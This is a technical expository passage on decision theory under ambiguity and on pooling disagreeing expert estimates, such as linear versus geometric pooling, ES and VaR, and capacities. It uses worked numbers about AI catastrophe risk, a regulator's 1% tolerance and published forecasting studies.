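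The worst case depends entirely on the most pessimistic assessor, and adding people to the panel can never lower it. The alpha-maxmin model of Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci reduces this dependence by giving some weight to the best case. At α = 0.5 it gives $3.5 billion for A and B, the same as the average. But it leaves out the estimates between the extremes. For three assessors with expected harms of $2 billion, $3 billion and $10 billion, the same α gives $6 billion, while the average is $5 billion.

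Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model takes account of every assessor. The weights wᵢ represent how plausible the analyst finds each one, and the function φ represents the dislike of ambiguity. If φ squares its input, the figure for A and B is the square root of (2² + 5²)/2, or about $3.8 billion. With tenth powers it is about $4.7 billion, and higher powers bring it arbitrarily close to the worst case of $5 billion. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to the plain average.

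Keeping w and φ separate makes it easier to update on new evidence. If the evidence favours A, the analyst can raise A's weight by Bayes' rule and leave φ unchanged. With 80% of the weight on A, squaring gives $2.9 billion, compared with a weighted average of $2.6 billion. The worst-case (maxmin) model doesn't provide a similar rule for shrinking the set of candidates as evidence comes in.

Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, also take a maximum, but they first subtract a penalty from the figures of less credible candidates. If B's penalty is $2 billion, its $5 billion counts as $3 billion, which still exceeds A's $2 billion. B stops affecting the result once its penalty exceeds $3 billion. Maxmin is the special case in which every admitted candidate has a penalty of zero and every other distribution has an infinite one.

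Macroeconomists often use another special case, called multiplier preferences. The analyst starts from one reference distribution and considers every alternative to it, with a penalty proportional to the alternative's relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The maximum then has a closed form:

max over Q of { E_Q[X] − θ × KL(Q, P) } = θ log E_P[ exp(X/θ) ],

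where P is the reference, KL is the relative entropy, and θ is an amount of money that sets the size of the penalty. The right-hand side is the entropic risk measure, so with the equal-weight pool of A and B as the reference and θ = $100 billion, the result is again $403 billion.

Someone who is sure that the pool is right but dreads large losses could therefore report $403 billion, and so could someone who is neutral about risk but doubts the pool. An observer cannot tell from a person's choices alone how much of their caution is about risk and how much is about ambiguity. *Aggregating and evaluating ambiguity in decision models*, a University of Waterloo thesis, calls this the identifiability problem. To separate the two, the observer also needs to see how the person chooses when the odds are known.

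### When caution lowers the figure

An analyst can put ES in place of expected harm in any of these formulas. For A and B at the 99% level, the worst case is then $500 billion and the smooth model with squares gives $361 billion. Both are above the $325 billion from pooling the probabilities neutrally, as one would hope, though this doesn't always happen.

Assessor C gives a 0.1% chance of a $1,000 billion loss. A and C both have an ES of $100 billion, so the maxmin, alpha-maxmin and smooth formulas all return $100 billion at any level of caution. The ES of the A–C pool is $145 billion. An analyst who takes the worse of the two assessors' figures therefore reports a lower ES than one who pools their estimates without any added caution.

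This breaks a requirement that Van Oosten and Wang (2026) place on any model of ambiguity aversion in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*. The figure should never be lower than the neutral one, which the paper takes to be the measure applied to the pool. The paper also requires that the figure not fall when beliefs become more dispersed, meaning that the candidates move further apart while their weighted average stays the same. The smooth model meets both requirements when the underlying measure is an expectation or its certainty equivalent. With averaged ES, however, more dispersion can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

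Splitting an estimate into several candidates and averaging their ES can greatly lower the result without making any loss less likely overall. Suppose a developer's single estimate is the A–B pool, with an ES of $325 billion. If the developer instead submits A and B as equally likely candidates, the average ES is $300 billion. If it submits three candidates that each assign 100% probability to one outcome, with weights of 98.75% for no loss, 1% for a $100 billion loss and 0.25% for a $1,000 billion loss, the average falls to $3.5 billion. Van Oosten and Wang warn that banks would have an incentive to adopt highly dispersed beliefs if regulators let them calculate capital requirements this way.

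Choosing another neutral benchmark would not fix the smooth model. Van Oosten and Wang prove that smooth-style averaging always matches evaluation under a single probability model only if the measure is an expected-loss certainty equivalent on the same scale as the averaging, and if the single model is the linear pool. Quantile averaging matches the average of ES figures, but the theorem does not apply to it because the theorem requires one set of probabilities for every option, and quantile averaging builds a separate distribution for each.

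Their own remedy is to be cautious about the weights. An analyst might start with equal weights, let A's weight range from 25% to 75%, compute the ES of the pool at every weight in that range, and report the highest. The result is $425 billion for A and B, with a weight of 25% on A, and about $147 billion for A and C, with a weight of about 47% on A. A more cautious analyst uses a wider range, and one who is neutral about ambiguity uses only the starting weights. Since the range always includes the starting weights, the result can't fall below the neutral figure. Van Oosten and Wang call a rule that turns beliefs and caution into such a set of pools an "ambiguity iron". This still has the form of a worst case under ETA, but it is taken over pools of the assessors' distributions.

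### One distribution that covers every candidate

An analyst who aggregates before evaluating can be cautious without weighting the candidate distributions. Mao and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest distribution that is at least as bad as every candidate and measuring its risk. They call this model aggregation and compare it with the worst-case approach, in which the analyst measures the risk of every candidate and takes the highest figure.

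"At least as bad" needs a definition. Under first-order dominance, one distribution is at least as bad as another if its exceedance probability is at least as high at every threshold. The smallest distribution that dominates both A and B follows whichever exceedance curve is higher, A's up to $100 billion and B's beyond it:

- a 98% chance of no loss
- a 1.5% chance of a $100 billion loss
- a 0.5% chance of a $1,000 billion loss

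Its expected harm is $6.5 billion ($1.5 billion plus $5 billion), and the worst case under ETA is $5 billion. At the 99% level, half of its worst 1% of cases are losses of $1,000 billion and half are losses of $100 billion, so its ES is $550 billion, compared with a worst case of $500 billion.

This composite combines A's 2% chance that something goes wrong with B's trillion-dollar worst outcome, and neither assessor endorsed that combination. It also isn't a compromise between them, because every weighted pool of A and B has an expected harm between $2 billion and $5 billion, and the composite's is higher.

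How much this matters depends on why the assessors disagree. If they disagree about the same danger, at most one of them is right, and the composite overstates the expected harm whichever it is. But if A's estimate covers only cyberattacks and B's covers only engineered pandemics, then both dangers are real, the combined expected harm is $7 billion, and even the composite is too low. An analyst has to establish what the estimates cover before treating any of these figures as cautious.

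Taking the higher exceedance probability at each threshold produces the same composite distribution as taking the larger loss at each percentile, whereas averaging the curves vertically and averaging them horizontally gave two different distributions. The composite therefore matches the worst case for exceedance probabilities at every threshold and for VaR at every level.

### Second-order dominance

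Mao and colleagues recommend a weaker standard, second-order dominance, for most applications. Under it, one distribution is at least as bad as another if its expected loss beyond t, E[max(X − t, 0)], is at least as large for every amount t. For A, this expected loss is $2 billion at t = 0, $1 billion at t = $50 billion, and zero from t = $100 billion upwards. For B, it is $5 billion, $4.75 billion and $4.5 billion at the same three values of t, and it reaches zero only at t = $1,000 billion. B is therefore at least as bad as A, even though a catastrophe is four times as likely under A.

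The smallest distribution that dominates both is then B itself. Its expected harm is $5 billion and its ES is $500 billion. These are the worst-case figures, so the two orders give the same results. The analyst also no longer has to defend a distribution that nobody proposed.

However, this version of ATE works badly with VaR. B's 99% VaR is zero, so the method gives zero, even though A's is $100 billion. Second-order dominance ensures that the aggregate is at least as risky as every candidate only under measures consistent with that ordering, and VaR isn't.

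Mao and colleagues also derive formulas for an infinite set of candidates, namely every distribution with a given mean and variance. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the results at the 99% level are:

| Measure | Worst case over the candidates | ATE, first-order dominance | ATE, second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 9.9 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| ES | 9.9 | 20.0 | 9.9 |

First-order dominance suits value at risk, and second-order dominance suits expected shortfall. If expected shortfall is paired with first-order dominance instead, the aggregate-then-evaluate figure is about double the worst case. If value at risk is paired with second-order dominance, the figure is about half the worst case.

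### When the worst case and the dominating distribution agree

With VaR, the worst case and first-order dominance give the same result for any set of candidates, provided that some distribution dominates them all. With ES, Mao and colleagues prove that the worst case and second-order dominance give the same result if the set is also convex. The two methods agreed for A and B even though that pair isn't a convex set, but they disagree for A and C.

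This is because ES is the total cost of the best reserve a government could set aside, and the two approaches differ in when the government chooses that reserve. In the worst-case calculation, it chooses after learning which assessor is right. It sets aside $100 billion if A is right and nothing if C is right, and the total cost is $100 billion either way. Under second-order dominance, it has to commit to one reserve before learning who is right. Its best choice is about $53 billion, which brings the total cost to $147 billion under either assessor.

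The worst case is a maximum over assessors of a minimum over reserves, and the ATE figure is a minimum over reserves of a maximum over assessors. The ATE figure can't be the lower of the two, because ATE fixes the reserve before the assessor is chosen, while the worst case lets the reserve be fitted to each assessor. If the analyst also admits every pool of A and C as a candidate, the worst case rises to the ATE figure of $147 billion, which is the ES of the pool with about 47% of the weight on A. The ATE figure doesn't change.

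The distribution behind that figure has a 1.9% chance of a loss of about $53 billion and a 0.1% chance of a $1,000 billion loss. Neither A nor C predicted a $53 billion loss, so second-order dominance can also add new outcomes.

Gaps like this also appear with real data. Mao and colleagues fitted three standard distributions to the daily losses on Apple shares from January 2019 to August 2021, and used the historical record as a fourth candidate. These four distributions do not form a convex set. At every level they tried, from 90% to 99%, model aggregation gave a higher ES than any of the four did.

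VaR and ES are also, in a precise sense, the only measures for which the approaches agree. Mao and colleagues consider measures that meet three conditions:

- adding $1 billion to every possible loss adds $1 billion to the measure
- doubling every loss doubles the measure
- increasingly accurate approximations to a distribution do not understate its measure in the limit

They then require the worst case to equal the measure of the dominating distribution for every set that consists of finitely many candidates and all their pools. The only measures that satisfy this requirement are VaR at some level under first-order dominance and ES at some level under second-order dominance.

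The result depends on the three conditions. Exceedance probabilities also agree with the worst case under first-order dominance, but they fail the two conditions about money because they are percentages. Expected harm agrees under second-order dominance as long as losses can't be negative, but it fails the condition on approximations once the theory allows unlimited gains. A regulator who has already chosen VaR or ES can use the theorem to find out when the order matters, but the theorem gives no reason to think either is a good measure of catastrophe.

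### Capacities

The first-order composite belongs to a larger family of ATE models that Van Oosten and Wang build on capacities. A capacity ν assigns every event a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one, and never assigns a smaller number to a more inclusive event. Capacities generalize ordinary probabilities, because their numbers need not add up across events that exclude each other.

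One cautious capacity gives each event the lower of the probabilities that A and B assign to it:

| Event | A | B | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 98% | 99.5% | 98% |
| A loss of at most $100 billion | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Some loss | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A loss of $1,000 billion | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

"No loss" and "some loss" are complements, but their numbers add up to only 98.5%. Each number is the probability a cautious person would rely on when they benefit from that event. A government that would bear the loss benefits if nothing happens, so it uses A's lower probability of no loss. An investor who will be paid if there is a catastrophe uses B's lower probability of a catastrophe. The missing 1.5% is the difference between A's and B's estimates, since the cautious person uses the less favourable estimate in each case.

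To get a distribution for a particular option, Van Oosten and Wang apply the capacity to events of the form "the payoff exceeds x". For losses, this becomes

chance that the loss is at most x = ν(the loss is at most x).

The government's distribution then has a 98% chance of no loss and a 99.5% chance of losing at most $100 billion, which is the first-order composite. The investor's distribution has a 0.5% chance of a payment. The probabilities within each distribution add up to 100%, but a catastrophe has a 2% chance in the government's and a 0.5% chance in the investor's, so no single set of probabilities could produce both distributions.

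Van Oosten and Wang prove that every mapping from options to distributions that meets three conditions comes from a continuous capacity in this way. First, an option that pays at least as much as another in every circumstance must get a distribution that is at least as good. Second, if a bounded series of options approaches some option in every circumstance, the distributions of the series must approach that option's distribution. Third, the result must be the same whether the decision-maker converts money into another scale of value before or after building the distribution.

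The linear pool and the first-order composite meet the condition on scales, but second-order dominance does not. In dollars, B dominates A. If the analyst first takes the square root of every loss, A's expected loss becomes larger than B's, so B no longer dominates. The smallest dominating distribution on this new scale, converted back to dollars, gives a 1.5% chance of losing about $8 billion and a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000 billion. Quantile averaging also fails the condition, because the average of two square roots is not the square root of the average. Under both methods, the representative distribution depends on the scale used to measure harm, which is awkward for harms such as deaths or social disruption that have no natural scale.

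### Matching probabilities and the representation theorem

In principle, an observer can measure a capacity from a person's choices instead of deriving it from a formula such as "take the lower probability". The observer offers a choice between a prize if no AI catastrophe happens next year and the same prize from a machine with a known probability of winning, then adjusts that probability until the person is indifferent. The result is the matching probability of "no catastrophe". The 0.25 and 0.28 in the urn example play the same role. A person with the cautious capacity built from A and B would be indifferent at 98%, or at 0.5% if the prize depended on a catastrophe happening.

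The procedure requires some events with agreed odds, so the theory assumes that they exist. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) proves that, under this assumption, anyone with reasonably well-behaved preferences has exactly one matching probability for each event. It also proves that these probabilities form an ordinary probability distribution only if the person is neutral about ambiguity, meaning that adding the same separate event to two bets never changes which one the person prefers.

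The main theorem in Van Oosten and Wang's paper on the two orders starts from five axioms, four of them mild. A person never prefers an option that pays less in every circumstance, is indifferent between options with the same known distribution, strictly prefers a known option that is certain to pay at least as much and might pay more, and has preferences without sudden jumps. The fifth is cumulative dominance, which they take from work by Sarin and Wakker. If, for every threshold, a person is indifferent between betting that one option will exceed it and betting that another will, then the person must be indifferent between the two options.

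A person satisfies all five axioms if and only if they rank options by converting each into a distribution with a capacity and then applying a measure to that distribution. The capacity is unique and equals the matching probabilities, and the measure is unique apart from the units used to express the ranking. Van Oosten and Wang call this the Choquet ATE model, after a method of integration that works with capacities. If the measure is expected utility, the model reduces to Choquet expected utility. Other measures also work if they change continuously with the distribution and always rank a better distribution as strictly better. ES narrowly fails the second condition because it ignores improvements outside the worst cases, but a blend of ES with a little expected harm meets both.

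Someone who takes the worst case under ETA should reject the cumulative dominance axiom. Such a person judges every bet by its less favourable assessor. For both the ambiguous loss that A and B disagree about and a known loss with the composite distribution, they put the chance of no loss at 98% and the chance of losing at most $100 billion at 99.5%. Cumulative dominance therefore requires them to be indifferent between the two. But they prefer the ambiguous loss, because its worst-case expected harm is $5 billion, while the expected harm of the known loss is $6.5 billion.

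The person can reasonably point out that the 98% assumes A is right and the 99.5% assumes B is right, and in a dispute over a single danger these assumptions can't both be true. A supporter of ATE can answer that the two percentages describe how the person is willing to bet and needn't fit any one account of the world. Much of the disagreement over the two orders is about whether that answer is acceptable. It seems easier to accept for a theory of how individuals choose than for a public risk estimate, which readers will take as a description of what might happen.

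### Diversification and the worst-case reading

In the Choquet model, one person is more averse to ambiguity than another if the first person's matching probability is no higher than the second's for any event. A person is ambiguity averse if some ordinary probability distribution assigns every event a value at least as high as their capacity does. The cautious capacity built from A and B meets this condition because it does not exceed A's or B's probability for any event.

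Supermodularity is a stronger condition. It requires, for any events E and F, that

ν(E) + ν(F) ≤ ν(E or F) + ν(E and F).

When E and F exclude each other, the right-hand side is the number for "E or F", so a bet on "E or F" is worth at least as much as separate bets on E and F combined. Suppose one bond pays $100 if there is a $100 billion catastrophe and another pays $100 if there is a $1,000 billion catastrophe. Under the cautious capacity, each bond is worthless because one of the assessors considers its payment impossible. But a combination of half of each bond pays $50 in either catastrophe. Both assessors put the chance of that at 0.5% or more, so the combination has an expected payoff of 25 cents under the cautious capacity.

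Van Oosten and Wang prove that the mapping from options to distributions favours such combinations exactly when the capacity is supermodular. A person with a supermodular capacity who likes to diversify when the odds are known also likes to diversify when the odds are ambiguous. Without supermodularity, someone who diversifies between known risks may refuse to do so between ambiguous ones. Outside the Choquet family, a mapping can favour diversification without any aversion to ambiguity, and their example is quantile averaging with equal weights.

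Supermodularity also connects the two orders. A person who follows the Choquet model acts as if they were taking the worst case over a set of probability distributions, which is a form of ETA, if and only if their capacity is supermodular. This holds for every measure that the theory allows. The set consists of every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the capacity does.

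The cautious capacity built from A and B is supermodular, so its ATE figure of $6.5 billion for expected harm is also the worst case over the set in the theorem. Its ES figure of $550 billion is a worst case over the same set, although the theorem doesn't cover ES. The worst member of that set is the composite, which has a 1.5% chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000 billion. The set is larger than A and B or their pools, and neither figure is a worst case over those. To reach the same figures with ETA, an analyst would have to add the composite to the candidates, as though a third assessor had proposed it.

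## Pooling a single catastrophe probability

Many assessors give a single probability, such as the chance that a frontier AI system will cause a defined kind of catastrophe within ten years, rather than a whole loss distribution. Suppose five assessors estimate this chance at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10% for the same system, and a regulator will allow the system only if the chance is at most 1%.

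The regulator could average the five probabilities, as in the linear pool, or take their median. A third common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The regulator multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The regulator could also skip pooling and count how many of the five estimates are within the tolerance.

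| Method | Result | Verdict at a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.52% | Fail |
| Median | 0.5% | Pass |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.41% | Pass |
| Majority of separate verdicts | 3 to 2 | Pass |

The system fails only under the linear pool, because the 10% estimate alone makes up about four fifths of the mean. If the tolerance were 2.2%, four of the five assessors would pass the system, but it would still fail under the linear pool.

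The median and the geometric mean have the opposite weakness, because they respond too little to a single high estimate. If the most worried assessor said 90% instead of 10%, the linear pool would jump to 18.5%, but the median would not change. The geometric mean would rise only to 0.97%, which is still a pass.

All of these verdicts also depend on who is on the panel:

| Panel | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
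|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.52% | 0.5% | 0.41% |
| Without the 10% assessor | 0.65% | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Without the 0.01% assessor | 3.15% | 1.25% | 1.02% |

If the most worried assessor leaves, every rule passes the system. If the least worried one leaves, every rule fails it.

### Order and pooling rule

When the assessors all mean the same catastrophe and give only its probability p, every harm measure is some function g(p). If the measure is the probability itself, then g(p) = p and the order of evaluating and aggregating doesn't matter, so the gap between 2.52% and 0.41% comes entirely from the pooling rule.

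The order can matter for a pass/fail verdict, as it did for the limits on expected harm. The system fails if we average the five probabilities and then test the result, but it passes if we test each probability and then average the verdicts, because only two of the five are fails.

For an odd-numbered panel, taking the median and then testing it against the tolerance gives the same result as testing each estimate and then taking a majority vote, because most of the estimates are within the tolerance exactly when the middle one is. The last row of the first table is therefore not independent support for a pass.

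### Log odds as a harm measure

Whether a difference comes from the order or from the pooling rule depends partly on how one describes the calculation. Suppose the harm measure is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). ETA with an ordinary average takes the log odds of the five estimates, which are −9.21, −6.91, −5.29, −3.89 and −2.20, and averages them to get −5.50. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.41%, the same result as pooling by the geometric mean of odds. ATE with the linear pool first averages the probabilities to get 2.52%, then takes the log odds, which are −3.65. One can therefore attribute the difference between 0.41% and 2.52% either to two pooling rules or to two orders with the same kind of averaging.

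Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a study of how to combine forecasts from AI models, give a general formula for such rules. For k forecasts it is

pooled probability = g⁻¹( (1/k) Σ g(pᵢ) ).

Setting g(p) = p gives the arithmetic mean, g(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives the geometric mean of odds, and g(p) = 1/p gives the harmonic mean. For the five assessors, the harmonic mean is only 0.044%.

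The smooth model of ambiguity has the same form, with φ in place of g. If φ is the square function, which curves upwards and so expresses a dislike of ambiguity, the five assessors' estimates pool to 4.57%. Log odds curve the other way for probabilities below 50%, so geometric pooling of a small catastrophe probability, read as an attitude to ambiguity, would express a liking for it. People who favour geometric pooling do so because they think the 0.41% it gives is a better estimate of the probability, separately from any question of caution.

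### Estimates of zero

A probability of zero has log odds of minus infinity, so a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are. If the least worried of the five assessors says zero instead of 0.01%, the linear pool falls from 2.522% to 2.520% and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean falls from 0.41% to zero.

Software needs a convention for such cases. Peng and colleagues return 0 if at least one forecast is 0 and none is 1, and 50% if both occur. They apply this convention to every pooling rule, including the arithmetic mean, which doesn't need it. That may be harmless for everyday forecasts, but on a catastrophe panel, a single assessor who forecasts 0 could reduce the pooled probability to 0, even under linear pooling.

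Replacing zeros with a small positive number doesn't solve the problem either, because the replacement largely determines the answer. If the analyst replaces the zero with one in 100,000, the geometric mean is 0.26%. With one in a million it is 0.16%, and with one in a billion it is 0.04%. The assessor may have had none of these numbers in mind and written zero because the form accepted only whole percentages.

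Careless high estimates distort the arithmetic mean more than the geometric mean of odds. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines several runs of an AI forecaster and counts any failed run as a forecast of 50%. If the other runs give about 95%, one failure in five lowers the arithmetic mean by about 9 percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by only about 4. The difference is larger for rare events. If four runs put a catastrophe at 0.5% and the fifth fails, the arithmetic mean is 10.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.4%.

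### The case for geometric pooling

In 2021 the researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to pool forecasts, which started a long argument. One of his examples used four estimates of the chance of nuclear war in a given year, ranging from 0.39% to 2.21%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.10% and their geometric mean of odds is 0.84%, so the pooled risk would again exceed a 1% tolerance under the first rule but not the second.

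Sevilla relied most on accuracy. Satopää and colleagues had found in 2014 that the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean or the median at pooling forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Later results from 847 resolved questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, also favored it. They were measured by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. When recent forecasts counted for more, the geometric mean scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. The choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule, since the geometric mean scored 0.130 when all forecasts counted equally, worse than the weighted arithmetic mean.

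He also argued that the arithmetic mean discards information from very low estimates. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider with private information puts it at 0.1%. If the insider had said 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds would give 0.33% instead of 1.04%. But as Alex Mennen pointed out, this example assumes that the person with the extreme estimate is better informed. An analyst who knew that should give the insider more weight under any pooling rule.

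Mennen argued for the opposite default in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Mennen imagines two experts, one who gives a claim a 10% probability and one who gives it 1%, and a reader who doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds converts to a probability of 3.2%.

Mennen offered another explanation for the accuracy results. Geometric pooling tends to give more extreme probabilities than averaging, and the forecasters in these datasets were underconfident, so any method that pushed the pooled forecasts towards 0% or 100% would have improved the scores. Sevilla tested this on Metaculus questions by pushing both kinds of pool towards the extremes, each by whatever factor worked best in hindsight. The two pools then had identical Brier scores, but the geometric pool still did better on the logarithmic score, where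 the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

If Mennen is right about the cause, the results don't transfer easily to AI catastrophe. Making a low pooled estimate even lower helps only if the assessors were underconfident. The degree of underconfidence can change even on one website. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards. Nobody has a comparable track record for people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

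### The objection from expected value

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the geometric mean can lead to bad decisions. In his example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and the other is a gamble worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One expert puts the probability of success at 10% and another at 0.1%. With the arithmetic mean of 5.05%, the gamble has an expected value of 25.25, which is more than the certain 10. With the geometric mean of about 1%, its expected value is about 5, so the certain option ranks higher.

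The same numbers could apply to a safety measure that costs $10 billion and would prevent a $500 billion AI catastrophe. A government would pay for the measure if it used the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, but not if it used the geometric mean.

Ord then lowered the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.001%, and the gamble is no longer worth taking even for a prize of 500,000. Ord found this absurd, given that one of the two experts still says 10%.

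In the same example, the order of aggregation and evaluation matters if the analyst gives up the linear pool. The experts value the gamble at 50 and 0.5, which average 25.25. Linear pooling of their probabilities gives the same value, as it always does for expected values. If the analyst instead pools the probabilities geometrically but still takes the arithmetic mean of the valuations, ATE gives about 5 and ETA still gives 25.25.

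A second example from Ord points the opposite way. Two experts put the annual chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years. The arithmetic mean of the annual probabilities implies a lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric mean about 100. Ord thought it was better to calculate the lifespan under each estimate and then average the results, which gives 505 years. This method was later named evaluate-then-aggregate (ETA).

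ATE can also give 505 years if the analyst pools the two experts' full distributions over lifespans. The lower figures come from pooling the annual probabilities and then assuming that the result stays constant. It should fall over time, because each year that the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert. Analysts can easily make the same mistake with AI risk when they convert annual probabilities to a longer period. Over ten years, annual chances of 10% and 0.1% become 65.1% and 1.0%, which average 33.1%. Averaging the annual chances first gives 5.05%, which compounds to 40.4% over ten years.

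Sevilla accepted part of the objection. He agreed that the arithmetic mean is right for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, but kept the geometric mean as the default for people who have each weighed all the considerations. He suggested the median for panels with badly calibrated outliers that the analyst can't remove.

Ord came to think that the question has no general answer, and gave a card game as an example. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one to each of three players, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each reports a 50% chance that the third player will win. Either of them would have reported 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it. The correct pooled probability is therefore 100%, which no average of 50% and 50% can produce.

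### Updating before or after pooling

Sevilla's main theoretical argument was external Bayesianity. A pooling rule has this property if updating each assessor's estimate on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) credits Genest (1984) with the result that geometric pools have this property.

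Suppose two assessors put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%, then see a worrying test result. Both agree that the result is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. To update by Bayes' rule, each assessor multiplies their odds by this factor of ten, called the likelihood ratio. The first assessor's probability rises from 10% to 52.6%, and the second's from 0.1% to 0.99%.

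| Pooling rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 26.8% | 34.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The geometric mean of the odds passes because multiplying every assessor's odds by ten also multiplies the mean by ten. For a single yes-or-no event, the median of an odd-numbered panel also passes, because the same assessor stays in the middle.

With fixed weights, the linear pool gives different answers depending on whether the analyst pools or updates first. Mennen questioned whether the weights should stay fixed. The test result was less surprising to the first assessor, who had thought a catastrophe more likely, so it is some evidence that this assessor is more reliable. If q is the probability of the result when no catastrophe is coming, the first assessor gave it a probability of 0.1 × 10q + 0.9 × q = 1.9q, and the second gave it 1.009q. Starting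 from equal weights, Bayes' rule raises the first assessor's weight to 65.3%. The weighted average of 52.6% and 0.99% is then 34.7%, the same as the analyst gets by pooling first.

Linear pooling is therefore consistent with Bayes' rule if the analyst treats the assessors as rival hypotheses and lets the evidence change their weights. If the analyst changes the weights in the same way under geometric pooling, updating before pooling gives 17.8% instead of 9.5%, so geometric pooling is no longer externally Bayesian. External Bayesianity is an advantage only for an analyst who wants to keep each assessor's weight fixed regardless of how well that assessor predicted the evidence. Fixed weights are hard to justify for a panel whose members disagree by a factor of a hundred.

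The result of geometric pooling can also depend on whether the analyst groups outcomes before or after pooling, a problem that *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* discusses. Suppose one assessor gives a 2% chance of an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of an AI-enabled pandemic, and another gives the same figures the other way round. If at most one of the two can happen, both assessors put the chance of some catastrophe at 2.01%, and pooling their figures gives 2.01%. But if the analyst first pools the three outcomes (cyber, pandemic and neither) geometrically, rescales the results to add up to 100% and then adds the two catastrophe probabilities, the answer is 0.29%.

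Linear pooling gives 2.01% both ways. Mennen used this kind of example to argue against averaging log odds. Sevilla first agreed, then changed his mind and argued that grouping outcomes is not a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. That reply is hard to use in practice because any definition of "AI catastrophe" groups many different events. A regulator who pools geometrically could lower the reported risk by asking about each type of catastrophe separately, even if every assessor agrees on the total.

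### What each rule assumes about the assessors

Much of this dispute comes from different assumptions about why the assessors disagree. Tammet and colleagues work out which rule is exactly right for two reports under various assumptions.

Averaging is right when the reports describe alternative cases and only one case applies, as long as the weights are the probabilities of the cases. Geometric pooling is right when both reports repeat the same evidence, or when both sources exaggerate by doubling their log odds. If the reports rest on independent evidence and the sources started from the same prior probability, neither rule is right in general. The correct formula is then

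combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ ÷ prior odds.

For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the answer depends heavily on where the two assessors started:

| Shared prior | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 53% |

Suppose one assessor puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If both started at 10%, the first has learned nothing, and the analyst should use the second one's 0.1%. If both started at 0.1%, the analyst should use the first one's 10%. If both started at 0.01%, each has found separate reasons to worry, and the combined probability is higher than either estimate. An analyst who receives only the two final figures can't tell which case applies.

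AI assessors probably fall in between, since they read much of the same research but also have evidence and judgments of their own. Tammet and colleagues simulated sources that each had one shared and one private observation. No single coefficient applied to both sources' log odds gave the right answer in every case, because the correct adjustment depended on the observations.

### Accuracy at low probabilities

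Recent comparisons do not show a consistent advantage for geometric pooling. Peng and colleagues took 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events, and tested whether two weaker models together could match the strongest model in their comparison group. Of 1,121 pairs, 6.2% did so with a plain average and 4.6% with the geometric mean of odds. But slightly more pairs came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score with the geometric mean (33.5%) than with the plain average (30.8%).

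Fitting the weights to past outcomes made a much larger difference. A linear pool with fitted weights matched the strongest model for 28.1% of pairs. These weights don't have to add up to one, so fitting can also correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall. But fitting requires a record of past outcomes, which a panel on AI catastrophe doesn't have.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* likewise found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. It notes that the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores, but that this argument doesn't cover the log-odds mean. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the arithmetic mean in forecasting tournament data, as expected if some forecasts are extreme outliers.

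None of these studies tests forecasts of catastrophes with probabilities around 1%, and the usual scores are poorly suited to that range. If the true chance of an event is 0.5%, a forecast of 2.5% is five times too high, but it adds only as much to the expected Brier score as a forecast of 52% when the true chance is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about fifteen times as much as the second.

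Tammet and colleagues explain the difference in terms of decisions, since each score is equivalent to the total loss from wrong decisions over every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a 1% threshold about 25 times the weight of a 50% threshold. They also prove that for any two estimates, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds fall on the same side of 50%. Counting how often each rule makes the right yes-or-no call at 50% therefore can't distinguish them, even if the two means fall on opposite sides of a regulator's 1% tolerance.

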